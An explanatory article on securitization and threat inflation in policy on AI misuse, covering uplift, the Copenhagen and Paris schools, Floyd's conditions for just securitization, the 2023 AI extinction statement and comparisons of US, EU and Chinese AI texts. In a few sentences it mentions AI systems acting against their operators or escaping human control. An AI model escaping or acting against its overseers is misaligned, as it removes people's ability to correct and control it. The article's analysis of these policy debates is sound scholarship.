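# Securitization and threat inflation in policy on AI misuse

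## What do "AI misuse", "securitization" and "threat inflation" mean?

On August 31, 2026, the US House Intelligence Committee published *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, a study of what the country had done since the September 11 attacks to prevent another such attack. One of its twenty recommendations concerns artificial intelligence. The committee wrote that the most capable AI models could make it much easier for terrorists to carry out destructive attacks, for example by helping them build a biological weapon.

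Warnings like this one have become common. They raise the factual question of how much danger comes from people who would use AI to do harm. They also raise the political question of what happens to laws, budgets and civil liberties once a government treats that danger as a matter of survival. International relations scholars had terms for both problems well before today's AI existed. Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures. Threat inflation, a phrase that spread during the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, means raising more concern about a threat than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support.

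### AI misuse

AI misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as cloning a voice to trick someone out of their savings. If a hospital's software misreads a scan, that is an accident, since nobody wanted that result. An AI system may also act against its operators' intentions, and researchers call this "loss of control" when nobody has a clear way to regain control of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, divides risks in a similar way. It puts scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under "malicious use", and faulty output and loss of control under "malfunctions". A third category covers "systemic" risks, such as job losses, that come from wide adoption of the technology.

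Distinguishing misuse from accidents matters in practice because misuse involves an adversary. Someone who wants to cause harm will look for a way around safeguards, unlike a faulty scan reader, so the usual remedies for accidents (testing, error reports, liability) only partly address misuse. An adversary also makes it much easier to present a problem as one for soldiers, police and spies. The boundary is not always clear. If an attacker uses an AI agent to attack one company's network and it spreads to a hundred others, the attack is misuse, but the spread may be a malfunction.

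Biological attacks and cyberattacks dominate policy on AI misuse, although fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are among the best documented forms. AI companies have adopted the same priorities in their own rules. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets one danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for offensive hacking.

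There is more direct evidence of AI misuse in cyberattacks than in biological weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests and inference. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, and nobody knows exactly how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits novices.

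### Uplift

How much harm misuse can do depends on what the AI adds. Uplift is how much more able a person is to do harm with AI than with the other tools available. To take a harmless example, suppose two people with no experience try to mend identical boilers, one with the manual and a web browser, the other with both of those and a chatbot. If both have the heating on by evening, the chatbot gave no uplift, even if its advice was good.

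*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. An alarming transcript in which a model explains something about a pathogen is therefore weak evidence of uplift by itself, because the same person might have found the information in a library. A test needs a control group to show what people could have found without the model.

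*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot experiment that made this comparison. The researchers asked people to carry out a complex but common laboratory procedure, some with only the internet and others with the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The pilot was too small for statistically significant results, so it supports no firm conclusion about the danger. The researchers distinguished uplift in knowledge from what they called real uplift, meaning a gain in what an unskilled person can physically do in a laboratory. A model might help someone a great deal with an exam on a procedure but hardly at all with carrying it out.

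To interpret an uplift figure, readers also need to know whose ability is in question and how much of a gain counts. In the developer's framework mentioned above, the weapons threshold concerns people without expertise in the subject, while the hacking threshold concerns people with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge. The framework describes the required gain only as "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes it for never defining how much is material. Without that definition, two people could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

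*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers who study human performance also use "uplift" in a neutral sense, for any measurable gain from AI, such as faster office work.

### Securitization and threat inflation

Suppose a school finds a threatening note in a corridor. The head teacher could treat it as a disciplinary matter. If the head instead tells parents that their children's lives are at stake and asks for locked gates and daily bag searches, that is a securitizing move, a statement that presents something as an existential threat and asks for exceptional measures. The children are the referent object, the thing said to be under threat, and the parents are the audience. If the parents agree, the head has securitized the note. If they refuse, the attempt has failed and remains only a move, according to *Securitisation Theory*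 (Eroukhmanoff, 2018).

That story is the same whether or not the note was a prank. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) make this point about states in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. To say that a government has securitized an issue is to say that the portrayal of it as a threat was persuasive, whether or not the issue truly endangers the state.

Threat inflation means raising concern about a threat beyond what the evidence supports. A burglar-alarm salesman inflates a threat if he tells a street with one break-in in ten years that the next is only weeks away, whether or not anybody buys an alarm. The usual scholarly definition, from Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), is an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify. "Attempt" suggests deceit, but many of the explanations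 they survey involve leaders who sincerely believed what they said. The plainer definition above covers both cases.

Realist scholars, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states in a world with no central authority, object that threat inflation is usually visible only afterwards. They argue that a leader with patchy intelligence has good reason to plan for the worst case, and that later critics, knowing how things turned out, mistake prudence for exaggeration. This objection limits how confidently anyone can use the term, but one can still compare what leaders said with the evidence they had at the time. A leader who says "we know this" needs stronger evidence than one who says "we cannot rule this out". On Iraq, Thrall and Cramer begin by asking why the Bush administration argued with such certainty without hard evidence.

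Threat inflation concerns how well a claim matches the evidence, and securitization concerns which rules a government sets aside. A case can involve both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Ordinary politics and regulation | Securitized |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat largely real** | Al-Qaeda before September 11, 2001 | Islamic State attacks in France, 2015 |
| **Threat inflated** | Saccharin in the United States, 1977 to 2000 | Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, 2003 |

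Al-Qaeda was a real threat before September 2001, but the US government treated it largely as a matter for intelligence officers and prosecutors, and this routine response fell short. *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (Gizmodo, 2026) quotes the original 9/11 Commission's finding that the CIA, the FBI or both had four apparent chances in 2001 to resume the search for two of the eventual hijackers.

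Eroukhmanoff uses France as an example of successful securitization. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande declared that the country was at war, imposed a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial powers at home, and stepped up air strikes in Syria. Eroukhmanoff stresses that securitization theorists do not deny that Islamic State existed or carried out attacks in Europe, but also notes that groups such as the IRA caused more deaths in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, while leaders in 2015 spoke of unprecedented barbarity. A real threat can still be greatly exaggerated, so the rows of the table are better read as matters of degree.

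The Iraq War is the standard case of both securitization and threat inflation. The Bush administration presented weapons programmes and links to al-Qaeda as grounds for war, and Congress and much of the public accepted the argument. After the invasion, inspectors found no weapons stockpiles.

The artificial sweetener saccharin is a smaller and less clear example. In 1977, after studies found bladder tumours in rats on very high doses, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It repealed the label requirement in 2000, after toxicologists had concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people. A realist could fairly say that officials in 1977 were being careful with the evidence they had. But the case does show an overstated danger being handled through hearings, labelling and repeal without anyone declaring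 an emergency.

Securitization and threat inflation tend to occur together. A politician who wants exceptional powers has good reason to exaggerate how urgent a danger is, and Eroukhmanoff writes that securitizing actors often do. The two theories also conflict somewhat. Securitization theorists are wary of measuring a threat from outside, since they think people partly create security issues by speaking of them, but nobody can call a threat inflated without some outside measure. An analyst can use both concepts only for separate purposes, using securitization to describe how a government treats an issue and threat inflation to assess the evidence for the threat.

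### Why the word "existential" matters

The original theory centres on survival because other political questions depend on it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver described a security problem as something that can undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". If the state falls, debates about schools or taxes no longer matter, at least not in the same form, so the threat to survival must come first.

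A simple calculation shows the effect of that step. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. If the attack would do $10 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year, which is less than it costs. If the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the safeguard prevents an average of $1 billion a year, which is far more than it costs. People can argue about the numbers in both cases. But if the attack would end everything of value, no finite figure can represent the loss, so even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies any price, and arguing about the numbers can't change that conclusion.

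Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by other scholars, distinguish three ways of talking about a danger by what each permits. In ordinary politics, the danger is one concern among many, and governments trade it off against other goods. A risk-based framing treats the danger as something to manage through precaution and regulation, with safety margins but no enemy and no emergency. The language of existential threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. They illustrate the difference with AI rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, a kind of reporting that aviation and drug regulators routinely require. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

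"Existential" has a narrower use in debates about AI, where it usually means a danger to the human species. Scholars use the term "macrosecuritization" when the referent object is larger than a state, as it is here. Listeners can easily confuse the two senses of "existential", and a very bad attack may not be existential in either. The September 11 attacks killed 2,977 people but never threatened the survival of the United States as a state, although the surge in security spending that followed would have suited a threat of that kind.

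### Overreaction and underreaction

A government that must decide before the evidence is complete can overreact, doing more than the danger warrants, or underreact, doing too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their harms arrives slowly, so acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

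How large and how reversible a measure is may matter more than when a government adopts it. A reporting rule adopted early does little harm if the government drops it when it proves useless. A new agency or surveillance power is harder to undo, even if the government adopts it late.

The harm from underreacting to a threat is sudden and easy to see, as it was in the attacks of September 2001, while the harm from overreacting tends to be spread over many years and over people who have little say. Eroukhmanoff lists torture, the Guantanamo Bay detention camp and wider surveillance of citizens among the measures that followed those attacks, and argues that they would probably not have existed, or lasted, without the language of emergency. Whether they would have existed without it can't be tested. The claim about why they lasted has some support, since the camp still held prisoners twenty years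 after it opened.

A government can also make both errors at once, because attention and money are limited. In its press release *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee conceded that for nearly 20 years the country had "an understandable myopia on counterterrorism" and neglected hostile states. The admission helped the committee argue for more work against foreign spies, but it is still plausible that focusing on one threat leads a government to neglect another. The same could happen within AI misuse if a government assigned its best people to preventing a rare biological attack and left hospitals to defend themselves against hackers.

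## How does an issue become a security emergency, and is that always bad?

The size of a danger does not by itself decide whether a government treats it as an emergency. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, far more than terrorism does, yet governments handle them with speed limits and seat-belt laws and have answered terrorism with wars and detention without trial. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of how an issue comes to be treated as an emergency in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School.

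Some statements change a situation as well as describe it, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. The Copenhagen School thinks calling something a security issue can work in much the same way. When a leader declares that survival is at stake, and the right people accept it, the declaration changes what the government is allowed to do.

### The Copenhagen model and the 2023 extinction statement

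On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence short enough to take through the model one step at a time. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

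The model begins with a securitizing actor, the person or group who presents something as a threat. This is usually someone who speaks for a state, such as a president or a defence minister. People listened to the signatories as experts, but the signatories could not suspend a law or call out the army. Several of them also ran the companies that were building the technology, so they already had some power to reduce the threat they were warning about, which is unusual for a securitizing actor.

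Next, the actor names an existential threat. Extinction qualifies, but the signatories did not say how it would happen. It could result from misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with AI, or from AI systems that escape human control. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The brevity attracted signatures but made the sentence less useful as a guide to action. Restricting who can use a model might stop a terrorist, but it would do little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

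The word "extinction" implies that the referent object is humanity, which makes the statement an attempt at macrosecuritization. Such attempts are inherently difficult because no government acts for humanity as a whole.

In the model, the actor then asks for exceptional measures. The statement fits this step badly because the signatories asked only for a "priority", and priorities compete in any ordinary budget. Their two comparisons do not settle what they wanted either, since governments handle pandemics mostly through vaccines and disease monitoring, and nuclear war through secrecy, deterrence and treaties. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the statement by comparing the dangers themselves rather than how much attention they deserve.

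Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nonetheless classify the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it concerns extinction, conveys urgency and lists AI alongside nuclear war, a danger that has led to exceptional responses in the past. But "mitigating" and "risk" are regulators' terms, and the sentence mentions no enemy or emergency powers. It is better described as half a securitizing move, since it states the threat in full but does not specify what measures should be taken.

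Finally, the audience must accept the claim. The center wrote that it wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their worry. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, an announcement posted the same day, said the aim was to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as respectable. Hendrycks said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. So the audience included experts, policymakers and the public, and the signatories did not ask any of them to grant a power.

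Whether the statement succeeded as a securitizing move depends on the standard. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set a low one, requiring only that the argument resonate enough to make it possible to justify emergency measures, whether or not anyone adopts them. The statement arguably met that standard, since politicians began to discuss extinction in public. If success requires actual emergency measures, it failed, because the main American response that year was the Biden executive order, with its ordinary reporting rules.

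According to the Copenhagen School, securitization is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and describes both a point of no return and a way out, and if the threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks at a border. The statement had plenty of authority behind it but offered no way out. AI had never caused a mass catastrophe, but the statement linked it to nuclear war and pandemics, which people already feared.

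### Who has to be persuaded?

The 1998 model is vague about its audience, and much of the criticism has focused on this. Stritzel (2007) argued that the theory combines two ideas that do not fit together, that a powerful person can change the situation merely by saying "security", whether or not anyone agrees, and that the audience must agree. If agreement is what counts, the word has no special power and scholars should study the whole process of persuasion.

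Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, takes the second view. He argues that context independently shapes who can speak credibly about security and how listeners understand them. In *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka survey the research that followed and distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote by a legislature. Prime Minister Tony Blair, for example, did not win over British public opinion on invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. The audience that matters most is therefore the one that can grant the power to act, which Balzacq and his co-authors call the "enabling audience".

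The governments of Vietnam and Indonesia both tried to present bird flu as a security threat, but political context affected the results. Vietnam has a centralised state, and the government's message met little resistance. In Indonesia, local authorities held much of the power and repeatedly frustrated the leaders in Jakarta. The virus was the same in both countries, so the danger alone can't explain the different outcomes.

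### Security without speeches

A second group of scholars thinks the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to speeches. The French scholar Didier Bigo and others, often called the Paris School, study the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, whom Bigo calls professionals of insecurity. These professionals share methods and data, claim to know more about threats than outsiders do, and compete for money and influence. Over time they bring new problems into their field.

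Migration in Europe is the standard example. Bigo argues that officials came to handle asylum, drug trafficking and terrorism as one continuous security problem because the same agencies were dealing with all of them. Similarly, Balzacq found that as officials linked the European Union's databases, more of them took on the work and outlook of security staff, without anyone having to declare an emergency. Other research concerns the waiting zones where governments hold people at airports, which often rest on ordinary laws.

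On this view, an AI company that routinely passes the names of suspicious users to the police has helped turn AI use into a security matter, even if no minister has ever mentioned extinction. A citizen who worries only about emergency powers could miss routine measures like this one. The weakness of the approach is that it sets no obvious limit on what counts as securitization. Police and border agencies have always kept records, and if every record counts, the word no longer distinguishes one government from another.

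### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Climate change created a different difficulty for the Copenhagen model. Politicians called it a security issue, yet they mostly responded with treaties, targets and regulation. The political scientist Olaf Corry proposed that this was a separate way of handling danger, which he named "riskification". A threat harms its victim directly and the aim is to stop it, whereas a risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm and the aim is to change those conditions, usually permanently and as a precaution.

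Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells build on Corry's idea by distinguishing three ways of talking about a danger, which the table below compares. The last row is an added illustration about companies that make DNA to order, which a would-be attacker might use to build a virus.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the problem** | An enemy or danger is about to destroy something valued | Certain conditions could lead to harm | An issue that people can measure, adjust and govern |
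| **Aim** | Defend against the threat | Improve governance and resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| **What it justifies** | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
| **Example: made-to-order DNA** | An intelligence agency secretly monitors every order | All sellers must screen orders and keep records | Lawmakers weigh the safety gained by screening against delays to research |

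Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management, the middle column, to the threat-based approach, but they also see a drawback. Unlike an enemy, who can surrender, a risk never quite goes away, so precautions have no natural end. People may come to accept insecurity as permanent and start to police their own behaviour. The authors therefore treat risk management as a stage on the way to ordinary politics, where AI would be one subject of regulation among others.

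The columns also overlap in practice. Screening every DNA order is a precaution, but if the government used the resulting records to investigate scientists in secret, it would belong partly in the first column. It is safer to classify a measure by what officials do with it than by the language they used to introduce it.

### Is an emergency ever justified?

Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he and his Copenhagen colleagues described security "as a negative", a sign that normal politics had failed. One reason is that leaders may use the language of survival to take more power than the danger requires. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, sums up the usual worries about treating non-military problems as security issues: a stronger executive,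 suspended rights, secrecy and state violence.

Public health provides some evidence for both sides. Stefan Elbe found that framing HIV/AIDS as a security issue drew attention and money to the disease. It also risked moving the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which could override patients' rights, and in poorer countries soldiers might receive treatment before other people. Jeremy Youde judged that framing bird flu this way clearly did more harm than good. He argued that a government that puts its staff and money into a single disease leaves itself exposed to others.

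These arguments concern typical effects and leave open whether some threats are bad enough to justify securitization. Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, thinks that some are. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory, which asks when and how a state may fight, to the question of when anyone may securitize. She first has to define securitization, because its start is much less clear than a war's. In her *Symposium introduction*, a short presentation of the theory for new readers, she says that an alarming speech and a persuaded audience are not enough. Someone must also take measures that most reasonable people would regard as exceptional.

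Floyd's conditions, in simplified form, fall under three headings.

Starting:

1. The existential threat is real, and likely enough to take seriously.
2. The referent object deserves protection. People always do. A state, a social order or an ecosystem does if it serves basic human needs.
3. The securitizing actor sincerely means to protect that object.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
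5. Securitization has a better chance of success than the alternatives.

Conduct:

6. The measures address only the threat that justified them.
7. Officials choose the least harmful of the measures that would work.
8. Officials respect core human rights, including those of suspects. These rule out torture and arbitrary detention.

Ending:

9. The emergency ends when the threat does, or at once if it was unjust from the start.
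10. Leaders announce the end publicly and withdraw the measures.
11. They take steps to repair the damage so that the emergency does not return.

The list separates questions that people often treat as one. The Iraq War fails the first condition because the weapons did not exist, even if President George W. Bush sincerely believed they did. Al-Qaeda was a real threat, so the campaign against it could meet the first condition, but the torture of prisoners fails the eighth. Floyd leaves out two familiar requirements of just war theory, that a legitimate authority must decide and that force must be the last resort, although the fifth condition partly covers last resort. The conditions for ending securitization are the easiest to put into law, for example through a sunset clause.

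Floyd's first condition, that the threat be objectively real, is the weak point, because a government usually has to decide before anyone can show whether it is met. People who disagree about AI and biological weapons disagree about whether the threat is real. Floyd's conditions cannot settle that dispute, though they do identify which facts they need to argue about. Some securitization scholars object to the first condition itself. They fear that asking whether a threat is objectively real abandons the theory's central insight, that communities decide together what to treat as a threat. Floyd has since moved further away from Wæver. *The Duty to Secure* examines whether states are sometimes morally obliged to securitize.

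### Why threats to humanity rarely become emergencies

Wæver worries that governments declare too many emergencies, while the political scientist Nathan Sears worried that they declare too few on behalf of humanity. In *Existential security* (2020), Sears proposed a security policy centred on human survival. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, he examined why attempts to securitize threats to humanity so often fail. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard had presented an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offered a way out, but states had still not done enough to remove the danger.

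Sears examined ten cases. Four had at least some success: biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet) and the ozone hole. The others were international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

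Sears found that the great powers could act together when they agreed that a danger threatened everyone. When each saw the issue mainly as a matter of its own national security, they tried to get ahead of one another.

The first failure was also the clearest. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, told it that the world faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected the plan's system of inspection and punishment, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. Baruch's speech failed even though it had every element of the Copenhagen model, including a way out.

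Other researchers accept much of this history but explain it differently. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) emphasises timing and incentives. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb endangered humanity, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the weapons. Nuclear deterrence may also make major wars rarer but far worse. The chance of disaster in any single year looks small, so each government has a reason to leave the problem to the next. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov also studied atomic energy in the 1940s, as well as climate talks from 1987 to 1992. They conclude that leaders in a world of sovereign states tend to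 "eternalize" such threats, treating them as a lasting condition.

Ten cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Sears's definition of failure also includes an inadequate response, so it is partly true by definition that failed cases left the danger in place. The finding that rivalry causes failure doesn't have this problem, but other factors may matter too. For example, industry's ability to replace the harmful chemicals at a bearable cost helped the 1987 ozone treaty.

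The same policies can also serve both national security and the safety of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up biological weapons programmes out of self-interest before they negotiated the convention that banned them. AI misuse may be similar. If one country requires its AI developers to limit help with biological weapons, other countries become safer too, because hardly any government wants terrorists to have such weapons. If a country protects its most advanced models from theft by a rival, it also keeps them from criminals. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect that if states see AI mainly as a way to defeat one another, they will invest in a race, take fewer precautions and find agreements harder to reach.

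Success might also be dangerous. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's framework would safeguard humanity or "globalise power". If a single authority could override states to prevent extinction, Wæver's worry about leaders who exploit emergencies would apply to the whole world, with no rival government to resist.

### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

Securitization theory sometimes comes close to fitting every possible outcome, and so explaining none. Scholars do not agree on when securitization has happened. Balzacq and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether the audience must accept the description of the threat, the proposed response, or both.

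Whether researchers conclude that an issue has been securitized can depend on the test they use. Johan Eriksson, studying computer security in Sweden, counted an issue as securitized once it was on the political agenda as a security problem, and found that information technology had been securitized in the late 1990s. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, studying the United States, looked for exceptional measures. She found mostly risk analysis and risk management, partly because private companies run much of the infrastructure, and called it a failed securitization. The two studies cover different countries, but the difference in tests alone could have produced opposite conclusions. The research on European migration has the same problem. Most scholars believe that the EU securitized migration, but Christina Boswell argues that after 2001 politicians there rarely linked migrants with terrorism in public,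 and that governments mainly used existing migration controls to look for terrorists.

Most studies examine successful securitizing moves. Successes alone are not enough to identify which conditions mattered, because failed moves may have met the same ones. Macrosecuritization is even harder to test because, as Buzan and Wæver concede, its audiences are difficult or even impossible to identify.

Some defenders reply that critics have mistaken what kind of theory securitization is. Vuori, who sides with Wæver, treats it as an account of what people do when they "speak security", and sees no need to make it a causal theory. No game of chess could refute the definition of checkmate, but people can still test the claim that players who castle early win more often. Similarly, the definition of securitization can be judged by its usefulness, while claims built on it can be tested, such as the claim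 that emergencies outlast their causes or Sears's finding about great powers. The reply is sound, but it also means that a researcher who says "this issue has been securitized" has not yet explained anything.

Another objection is that the theory ignores whether the threat is real. Its defenders say it takes no position on that. They argue that evidence alone never explains why a community accepts that something is a threat, because the community's needs and interests also matter. The different treatment of terrorism and climate change supports them. *Emergency measures terrorism and climate change on the security agenda* describes how leading participants in the "war on terror" understood and addressed the two dangers in radically different ways, which a comparison of the harm alone could not explain. Balzacq and colleagues add that the theory leaves room for facts about the world to help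 explain why people see something as a threat.

Because the theory depends on someone declaring a threat, it also misses dangers that nobody can safely mention. Lene Hansen, a political scientist in Copenhagen, gave the example of women in Pakistan at risk of honour killing, who might put themselves in more danger by speaking out.

Securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real. That suits a historian, who can use the same steps to explain the Iraq War and the French state of emergency of 2015. But a minister who has just received a warning about AI and biological weapons must decide whether to believe it. The theory can help the minister identify what the speaker is asking for and who would have to agree, but the evidence for the threat has to come from elsewhere.

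## Who presents AI misuse as an existential threat, and who is persuaded?

American scientists, defence advisers and regulators all warn about AI, but they warn about different dangers and want to protect different things. It therefore helps a minister to know what kind of speaker a warning came from. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure the differences between speakers by analysing twenty-five American texts.

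### Scientists, security bodies and regulators

The study examined government documents, statements by scientists and other technical experts, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. Texts that played down the dangers of AI were also eligible, so that the sample would not simply confirm a hypothesis. The study labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

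"Security" came up 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, against 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times and alongside "adversary" once, so speakers who described an enemy hardly ever discussed rules at the same time. Terrorism was close to absent, occurring 20 times in the listed word pairings against 71 for "adversary". The enemy in the security documents was mainly China.

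Their clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order.

| Share of all codings in the document | Security commission, 2019 | Biden order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission referred to China 696 times. In the Biden order the largest code was "risk", at 42.24%.

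Scientists mostly presented humanity as the referent object, the thing under threat. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading researchers, issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024 that warned of possible catastrophe for humanity and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identified the same referent object even in an article that dismissed talk of extinction, because its author still thought AI posed lesser dangers to people everywhere.

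They attribute the pattern to each institution's purpose. They also consider whether it depends instead on who is president, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But Trump's December 2020 order on AI in federal agencies also treated security mostly as a matter of managing side effects, and they leave the question open.

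The militarization code evidently picks up a document's subject as well as its alarm. A third document, a 2020 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, scored 43.7% for militarization, four times the commission's score. The research service writes neutral background papers for legislators, and this one was about AI and national security. Genre also affects the scores, since an executive order consists largely of instructions to agencies and will naturally be full of regulation. The two documents in the table differ in year and president too, so it is unclear which difference produced the gap. The article reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way, and the texts come from one country and stop in 2024. The broad finding that security bodies talk about adversaries and scientists about humanity is still believable, because it holds across several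 documents and is roughly what one would expect, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was an exception among technical experts. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027. He wanted the United States to get there well ahead of China and AI companies to guard their secrets against Chinese spies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay as national securitization because it presents the "free world", represented by the United States, as under threat. They also point out that he founded an AI investment firm.

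The researcher Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 that this narrative is dangerous because it encourages the race between states that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also fear. In their most extreme scenario, a country attacks its rival's data centres when it is about to fall permanently behind.

Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, while countries in a close race could not. With such a lead, he argued, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the country that is behind would take the deal or try harder to catch up. Baruch's 1946 proposal on atomic energy was a somewhat similar offer from a country with a clear lead, and the Soviet Union rejected it. That is only one case, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's view.

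It is also possible to support some of his proposals without the others. Someone who cares mainly about misuse could support better protection against spies, which also keeps models from criminals, without accepting the race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a similar but more general view. They think the effect of securitization depends less on whom it is meant to protect than on how people frame the threat and which measures they choose.

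Some official bodies already held similar views. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot set policy, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of highly capable AI. It is not known whether the essay influenced the recommendation.

### The same words in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts that the United States, the European Union and China issued between 2023 and 2025. These included the Biden order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Where Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages by meaning, Guo and Zhang had a computer map which terms occur near one another. The program looked at fifteen words at a time and scored each pair of terms with a standard measure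 called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

p(x) is the share of fifteen-word windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if two terms occur only together and 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict. The program dropped weakly associated pairs and joined the rest into a network.

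Guo and Zhang then asked which terms were linked to the most others. A score of 0.388 on this measure means that a term was linked to about 39% of the others. They also calculated eigenvector centrality, which is high for terms whose neighbours are well connected, and took it as a sign of the machinery through which a government acts.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
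| Term with the most links | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, meaning safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term most closely tied to "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

One paper concludes that European, American and Chinese officials use the same vocabulary for different things, a problem it calls "structural incommensurability". European officials treat AI as a product to certify before sale, American officials treat it as a system to manage within each sector, such as schools or banks, and Chinese officials treat it as part of the infrastructure of social order. A treaty on "AI safety" could therefore commit one signatory to inspecting products and another to labelling synthetic videos, with each believing that it had kept its word.

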